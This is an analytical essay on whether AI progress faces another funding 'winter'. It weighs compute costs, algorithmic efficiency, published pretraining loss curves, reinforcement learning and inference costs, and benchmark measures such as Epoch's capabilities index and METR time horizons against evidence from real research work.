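Sutton attributed the success of general methods to the falling cost of computation. That cost is still falling, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Measured in doublings, however, this accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in training computation. Most of the rest comes from higher spending, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. The chess and Go researchers Sutton described got cheaper computation whether or not anyone believed in their work, but today's developers need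 investors who will more than triple the budget every year. A loss of confidence could therefore slow the technology directly.

Some of this growth will be hard to repeat. Part of it came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI's *Longest training run* projects that these will reach their economic limit around 2027. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that leading labs have increased their computing power faster than that partly because they started with a small share of the world's supply.

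### How fast algorithms are improving

Developers also learn to do more with each unit of computation. Researchers measure this algorithmic efficiency by how much the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that this requirement halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate a gain of about three times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher but broadly consistent estimate.

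In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the published figures and guesses a rate of about tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. His guess includes gains from training after pretraining, which most estimates only partly capture. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and the wide range is probably the most useful part of his answer.

Efficiency matters to the winter debate because it might keep progress going if budgets stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would. They removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most individual improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Going from an LSTM, an older type of network, to a modern Transformer improved efficiency by a factor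 of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, however, from about 8 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, the researchers estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. This is a very long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer they trained had 29 million parameters. Two changes account for 88% of the estimated gain on a logarithmic scale: the move to Transformers and the 2022 advice on how to split computation between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scale, so much of the apparent flow of new ideas may come from applying a few ideas with more and more computation. If so, a spending freeze would slow efficiency gains too.

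Better data may explain much of the remaining improvement. For the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and his collaborators trained small models with combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The researchers leave open whether the gains from data depend on scale, as the Transformer's do. These gains might be smaller for large models, which can absorb poor text more easily. Most of the datasets were also just better selections from the same collection of web pages, and developers can improve that selection only so far.

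### The old causes, compared with today

Developers have largely overcome the specific technical limits of the earlier winters. Machine translation in the 1960s failed on ambiguous words, but a Transformer adjusts its representation of each word using the words around it. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "python", which suggests a reptile until it appears in a sentence about programming languages. Go programs limited the combinatorial explosion by learning, from games against themselves, which positions were promising. Developers can also retrain a model on new text instead of finding and editing thousands of rules, but retraining is expensive, so maintenance is still a problem.

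Funding has changed just as much. In 1973, a few British officials could cut off a field's funding because hardly anyone else was paying for it. Now the money comes mainly from companies and their investors. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. No single agency could end that spending with a critical report. But in 2022, Chawla and colleagues were worried about how few companies controlled the talent, computers and data. The funders are also betting on much the same future demand. If it falls short, several could cut back at once, as the many buyers of expert systems did.

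Mass use is the change with the least precedent. According to Ho, close to a billion people use ChatGPT each week, far more than ever used expert systems. In *The end of the winters*, Fenollosa (2025) argues that today's models would stay valuable for decades even if they never improved. He thinks share prices are inflated but expects at worst an "AI autumn", in which researchers who lose their funding turn to making smaller and more efficient models.

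This is a good argument that AI will not disappear, but a weaker one that it will avoid a winter. A winter is defined by a fall in both research funding and interest, and Fenollosa's autumn includes the fall in funding. Expert systems also stayed in use after their market collapsed. Popularity should help to keep interest up, but users may not pay enough to cover the cost of serving them.

Today's AI hardware is more adaptable than a Lisp machine. Chipmakers designed graphics processors (GPUs) for images, but researchers found that they also suited neural networks. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, trained on two GPUs in six days. The same chips can run almost any neural network, so they wouldn't necessarily become worthless if model designs changed. But companies now buy chips designed mainly for AI, which would be hard to use for other work if demand for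 AI fell. If cheaper chips replaced them, their makers and owners would suffer as Symbolics did, though AI itself would probably benefit.

Overpromising is the one cause of earlier AI winters that hasn't weakened. In October 2022, Chawla and colleagues warned that the failure of heavily promoted projects such as self-driving vehicles could bring another winter. ChatGPT appeared the following month, and interest soared. Disappointment in one part of AI evidently doesn't have to spread to the rest. But the promises now concern the general method itself, so if it falls short, investors may have less to move on to.

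### Does statistical learning have its own limits?

Faster computers couldn't overcome the combinatorial explosion in the AI programs of the 1970s. Some critics think statistical learning has its own fixed limit that more spending can't remove.

The exponent in the scaling law, which determines how quickly returns diminish, is one candidate. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked four improvements made since 2017, and the two had nearly the same exponent. The improvements had reduced the compute needed for training by a fixed factor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the exponent also depends on the data. The exponent for model size averaged 0.98 on artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before, but was about 0.5 on real text. Models improve more slowly with size when the data is more complex, and developers can't simplify what the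 models have to learn about the world. The exponent isn't completely fixed, though, since the move from LSTMs to Transformers improved it.

The method's need for data may be another limit. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples. He thinks developers have mostly given them more and better examples. If so, models will do worst in fields where examples are scarce or nobody can easily check an answer.

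Any limit on what current AI methods can achieve must be fairly high. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026, after a steep improvement in pretraining loss. But mathematics is unusually well suited to training because a computer can check a proof, and success there is weak evidence that models will do well at work that is hard to score.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field needs new ideas. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he dates the "age of scaling" to roughly 2020–2025 and expects research to matter more again from 2026. Thinking of new ideas may not cost much, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that the best ones can look unimpressive in small experiments. A cut in spending could therefore slow the search for a better method as well as work on improving the present one.

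## Does more training still pay off?

Late in 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published that December, described what had happened at each company. OpenAI had trained a model called Orion to succeed GPT-4, but it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A new version of Google's Gemini was not meeting the company's expectations. Anthropic had said it would release its largest new model, Claude 3.5 Opus, by the end of the year, and then removed the date from its website.

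The year's releases seemed to fit, since the leading developers kept putting out surprisingly good small and mid-sized models but no very large ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis explained the missing models differently. By its account, Claude 3.5 Opus had trained well, and Anthropic was using it in-house to write training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. If Anthropic could move most of a large model's ability into one that cost customers a fifth as much, it had little reason to sell the large one.

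If SemiAnalysis was right, large training runs were producing benefits that customers couldn't see, but nobody outside the companies could check this. Headlines still declared that scaling was over, and the idea soon reached policy research. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) wrote that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and pointed out that governments were about to pass or revise AI laws that assumed larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable models.

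### A shortage of chips

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. GPT-5 followed that summer. Each earlier GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, so by that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations for pretraining. OpenAI instead used fewer than it had for GPT-4.5.

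A shortage of chips could explain this without OpenAI having given up on pretraining. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations would have tied up at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI needed the same chips for experiments and for serving users, which took 44% of its computation by one estimate. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance, mainly by training models to reason. Transformer concluded that scaling had paused but not ended, and Epoch AI's researchers expected it to resume with GPT-6.

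If a shortage of chips were the problem, pretraining loss should start falling again once new data centres open, but more chips wouldn't help much if the method had stopped working.

### OpenAI's loss record

Developers had kept their loss figures secret, so for almost two years outsiders could only guess. OpenAI published its own record in November 2026. Its stated purpose was to persuade developers to adopt common limits on pretraining loss and not to cross each limit until they could monitor their models better.

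On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving open mathematics problems about 0.76. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next fragment of code a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, associates each of these seemingly small steps with a new kind of ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning, and models with a loss below 0.8 brought transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He adds that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss.

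*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, then fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. On the first line, loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. On the second, which starts in February 2026, it falls by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

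Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the older rate and about five months at the newer one. The timing therefore depends heavily on which rate continues, and the newer rate is based on less than a year of models.

The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 did better than the models just before and after it, but pretraining didn't start to improve again until GPT-5.3.

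The reporters of 2024 were right that, by OpenAI's own preferred measure, its pretraining had barely advanced since GPT-4. But it was a mistake to conclude that it couldn't advance. The later fall in loss is roughly what we would expect if a chip shortage had caused the slowdown.

### Why did loss start to fall faster?

Under the scaling-law formula, loss should fall slightly less each year if computation grows steadily. Either something else changed in 2026 or the measurements are misleading.

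OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. This is the best-informed explanation available, but it is vague and doesn't account for why years of investment would all have produced results in the same few months.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI spent about two years failing to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied everything it had saved up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about that month, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company also had far more chips by then than its models had been using. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, and GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have followed Spud by five or six months, so there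 was time for at least one more large run. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the null hypothesis that any more exciting explanation has to improve on.

If this was a catch-up, neither of METR's lines is a good guide to the future, because the first covers the period when progress was blocked and the second covers the catch-up itself. A rate averaged over both periods would be more useful. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of about 0.91. If OpenAI reached 0.76 around September 2026, as gw's dates suggest, loss fell by 0.15 in three and a half years, or about 0.043 a year. At that rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 17 months. This is still twice as fast as METR's first line, so even if the recent gains were a catch-up, pretraining is in better shape than it looked in 2024.

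The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi reports this concern but doubts it, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small test set makes every figure less certain, but OpenAI gave all the models the same test, so chance would have to favour newer models repeatedly to produce a steady fall.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments, could also distort the comparison. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary and tends to put more text into each fragment, which makes each fragment harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the models after GPT-4 look slightly worse than they were, and the flat years look flatter than they were. That would exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it wouldn't cause the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers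 again.

The choice of code as the test material may also matter. Developers have put increasing effort into coding, and a model trained on more code would improve faster on OpenAI's test than on ordinary prose. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably didn't train on OpenAI's private code, so a model can reach a loss well below GPT-4's without being familiar with that code. Microsoft's result doesn't show that the same is true for a loss as low as 0.76. Microsoft also prioritizes coding, so its result doesn't rule out that the improvement is smaller on ordinary prose.

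The remaining explanation is that AI systems are now helping to design their successors. OpenAI says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, but gives those contributions the smaller share of the credit. Anthropic more firmly credited human research for a jump in its own results earlier in the year, with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify came from this research, which it confirmed by interviewing the people involved. Anthropic also conceded that this was the evidence it could least support in public. Outside review hasn't helped readers much, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

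A catch-up, possibly exaggerated a little by the test set, seems to fit the evidence best. It requires no new cause, matches the dates, and agrees with what OpenAI says about itself. If stored-up research and idle computing power caused the acceleration, the fall in loss should slow during 2027 as OpenAI uses them up, but if AI help is the larger cause, the fall should continue or speed up.

### The unknown floor

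Any forecast of loss also depends on the irreducible floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, which OpenAI doesn't know for its test set. The floor exists because some of what programmers write is arbitrary, such as the name of a variable, and no model can predict it.

Two guesses show how much this matters. Suppose the floor is 0.50. A model at 0.76 then has 0.26 of reducible loss, and getting to 0.70 means cutting that to 0.20. With the original 2022 exponent, this takes about 5.5 times the computation. Now suppose the floor is 0.65. The reducible loss has to fall from 0.11 to 0.05, which takes about 170 times the computation. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year and nothing else improves, the first case takes about one year and the second more than three. (The exponent for OpenAI's models on OpenAI's code may be quite different, so these figures are only an illustration.)

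A slowdown in the curve could therefore mean either that more training had stopped improving the models or that they had little left to learn that the test set could measure. Pachocki may be right to expect larger leaps in ability near the curve's floor, but this belief is also convenient for a developer because it makes a flattening curve look like good news. Only tests of finished models can show whether he is right.

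### What loss leaves out

Loss has a bigger limitation as a measure of progress. Developers calculate it for the base model, before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns afterwards. Letting a model reason at length before answering makes it far more capable, but doesn't lower its loss either.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point with OpenAI's own models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December reply to Pachocki, compares pretraining loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

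| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable.

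By the same figures, GPT-4.5 was better than its reputation suggests. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o without the reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, so the extra pretraining did help. But it helped less than reinforcement learning did at the time, and the model cost more to run. A company with limited chips had good reason to use them for reasoning training instead, and a reader of the 2024 headlines could easily have mistaken that choice for a failure of scaling.

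Pachocki would say that pretraining still deserves much of the credit for o3, because it creates abilities that later training draws out. GPT-4 could already reason productively in writing, which led OpenAI to train for that ability. Kaplan's figures don't contradict this. They show that a base model can have much more ability than its first release displays, so progress can continue for a year or two without any improvement in loss, though they don't show how long this could last.

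### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from the first Claude to the company's recent internal models. Loss falls over time at both companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, not their heights. A lower loss at one company is therefore not evidence that it has the better model.

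Anthropic, like OpenAI, improved its models for a time while pretraining loss hardly fell. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Because the two rivals used different data, the pattern at OpenAI is less likely to be an accident of its test set.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed on the old pattern. Much of the recent progress therefore came from better methods and data, or from transferring abilities from larger models to smaller ones, rather than from making every model bigger. An optimist can take this as a sign that developers still have plenty of room to scale up, but it is less comforting for anyone who has spent heavily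 on the assumption that only the largest training runs matter.

### Can reinforcement learning keep growing?

By 2026 few people could still argue that training had stopped working. The newer worry is that the gains since 2024, though real, came from reinforcement learning and inference compute, and that developers can't keep increasing either at the same rate.

The timing gives this some support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures. The exception was a machine-learning test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress may have been slower there because reinforcement learning hadn't focused on that kind of task, or because the rules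 stop a model from using more computing power to improve its answer.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord argues against reinforcement learning because it gives a model so little feedback for the computation it uses. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every fragment of text, and a million fragments at a loss of 0.9 carry about 1.3 million bits of information. In reinforcement learning on a long task, it may write a million fragments and then receive a single pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit.

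That comparison understates the value of reinforcement learning, because some bits are more useful than others. Most of what a model could learn from ordinary text is trivial, such as which of two synonyms the writer preferred. Learning that a plan for fixing a program worked is much more useful. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows that a modest amount of this feedback can improve a model a lot.

Ord's point about growth is harder to answer. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens on each of its test tasks, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that around a million of those tokens were output. The length of task that models can complete had been doubling every seven months. If the number of output tokens grows at the same rate, then after three and a half years one attempt at a 96-hour task would take about 64 million output tokens. A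 developer would have to pay for many such attempts to get a useful amount of feedback.

Budgets also limit how long reinforcement learning can grow faster than total training computation. Suppose it starts at 1% of a model's training computation. A developer can increase it a hundredfold and only double the total, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that developers had nearly reached this point by 2025, with xAI's Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5. The recent acceleration would then be a one-time gain that moves the longer trend forward by less than a year.

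Progress since then looks sustained. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separates the capability scores by company and finds that each of the two leaders sped up once. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Both then continued at about the new rate, as far as the sparse data can show. He suspects that Anthropic sped up because it began large-scale reasoning training, a year or so after OpenAI, and not because of help from AI. If he is right, OpenAI has kept up the faster pace for about two years. His argument concerns finished models, so it can't explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect.

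### Is inference getting too expensive?

A faster pace could still be unsustainable if each new model needs more computation to produce an answer. Ord has argued that the cost of running AI agents is also rising exponentially, and that the hourly cost of some models is now close to that of a person. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research disagrees in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*.

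Both sides can be partly right, because a model that does a day's work can cost more than one that does an hour's work and still be a bargain. A reader of Redwood's post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than the length of task that models can complete. Suppose task length doubles every seven months. If cost also doubles every seven months, the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same. If cost doubles every five months, the ratio roughly quadruples in three years, so an agent that started at a quarter of a person's cost ends up costing about the same as a person.

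Even the starting cost of AI relative to human labor on these tasks is uncertain, because Ord says it isn't clear how many output tokens o3 typically used. At $15 per million output tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price in 2024, a million-token attempt costs $15, or $30 per completed task if half of attempts succeed. If each attempt used all 16 million tokens, all billed at the output price, a completed task would cost $480. The true figure probably lies between $30 and $480, since input tokens are cheaper. A skilled person paid $150 an hour would charge $225 for an hour and a half.

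METR has since made this comparison directly on one research problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent is cheaper than a person for the same improvement and above which the person is cheaper. METR chose a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026.

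GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no improvements that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Across the six models, the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. These are modest results on a record that volunteers had already improved at least 77 times, and METR says its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. The results still give Ord some support, because past a few thousand dollars, spending more on inference achieved less than paying a person would have. They also support Redwood, because newer models got results at budgets where older ones got none.

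Developers can also make answers cheaper by training a smaller model on solutions that another model found through long, costly searches. SemiAnalysis said in 2024 that Anthropic was doing much the same thing with Claude 3.5 Opus. Some spending that looks like a running cost is therefore closer to an investment in the next model.

The cost problem is therefore partly one of delay. *The Price of Progress* estimates a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a new ability that first appears at ten times the price customers will pay takes about two years to become affordable. A company that builds data centres because of the first demonstration has to pay for them in the meantime.

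## Are AI systems still improving, and does it show in real work?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, the two measures most likely to reveal a stall, were both still rising as of November 2026. But both rely heavily on tasks a computer can grade, and models do much worse on the messier tasks people give them at work.

### How Epoch puts many tests on one scale

No single test can track AI progress for long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't go much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

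Epoch gets around this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It predicts each model's score on each test:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units above it scores 95%. Beyond that, more ability hardly raises the score, so Epoch needs a harder test to tell models apart. Because some models took several of the tests, Epoch can compare GPT-4 with a 2026 model even if the two never took the same test.

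Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A point has no natural meaning; 20 points is the gap between those two models, which came out about 14 months apart.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
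| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166, later 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the models before them. Extended to 12 November, it reaches 168, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 that week, which is about five months ahead of the trend but still just inside the range.

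OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later, which makes a fluke less likely. But the score of the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, changed from 166 in Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 169 when the newsletter later listed it. If Epoch's recalculation also raised the scores of other recent models, it accounts for part of the jump above the September trend line. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a milder speed-up, to 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

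In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to all such comparisons. He argues that to say AI is speeding up or slowing down, you need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. He seems to be right, so "14 points a year" can't prove that real ability is growing steadily. But to check for a stall, we only need to know whether new models beat old ones, and they clearly do.

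### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. A flexible curve can always fit past data, so Epoch judged eight candidate curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

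On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models. The second line began after a jump and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the study supports a speed-up but provides little evidence about its future shape.

On WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. But the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

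### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which has five steps:

1. METR collects over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from questions that take a few seconds to projects that take more than a day, and a program can mark all of them.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times.
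3. It runs each model on every task, usually six times.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and again at 80%.

The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, (t/h)^k equals 1/4. If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours when k is 1 and 1.5 hours when k is 2/3. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

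A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take people about 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

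METR's original data, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019, or slightly more than tripling each year. METR updated this work on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These figures come from The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In April, Timothy Lee had calculated that models would reach week-long tasks in 2027 if the horizon kept doubling every six or seven months.

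### Why the newest estimates are so uncertain

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap of nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster pace.

The range is wide because METR can only place a model's limit somewhere between the tasks the model can do and the tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left few to set an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. METR had enlarged the set of tasks only that January, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new set nearly saturated. By May, METR warned on its website that any figure above 16 hours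 was unreliable.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off work to try it. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The November update added much longer tasks, but according to Faisal most of its human times are estimates too. If the estimates are most inflated for the longest tasks, the horizon will appear to grow faster than it does. I trust the direction of METR's curve much more than the figure of 3.6 months.

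In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the whole design is flawed because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a very small, biased sample of people. If METR's testers were unusually slow, every model's horizon would be too long by about the same factor, but the doubling time would hardly change. The complaint about the tasks is more serious, because a model could improve quickly on tidy tasks and slowly on everything else.

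### Mathematics and puzzles

AI systems made large advances in autumn 2026, in each case on problems where a computer could check the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI #196*.

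### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's researchers now hand much of their daily work to AI agents, which succeed more often than they did in March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports that between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

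In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to estimate how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%. He got about 16 minutes, after raising the figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Similar data from Google gave about nine minutes. He then estimated what METR's benchmark would predict for current models, using a rule of thumb that this 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The predictions were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and he found that the gap was widening.

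Part of the gap arises because the two measurements time different people. METR's testers start a task unfamiliar with it, like a new contractor, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam accepts that this might explain a factor of up to ten. Even if it explains the full factor of ten, the benchmark still overstates performance on real work by three or four times, which is about two doublings, or roughly seven months of progress at METR's latest pace.

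The choice of 80% also matters a great deal. Drawing METR's kind of curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a rough idea of both horizons (taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths):

| Month | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

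By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. Two data points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the estimates are consistent with Naam's view that reliable performance at work is improving much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

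Naam's growth rates could be too low for another reason. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If researchers now give agents difficult three-hour jobs that they used to do themselves, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) report from September found that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Success also varied widely with the type of work. By November, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

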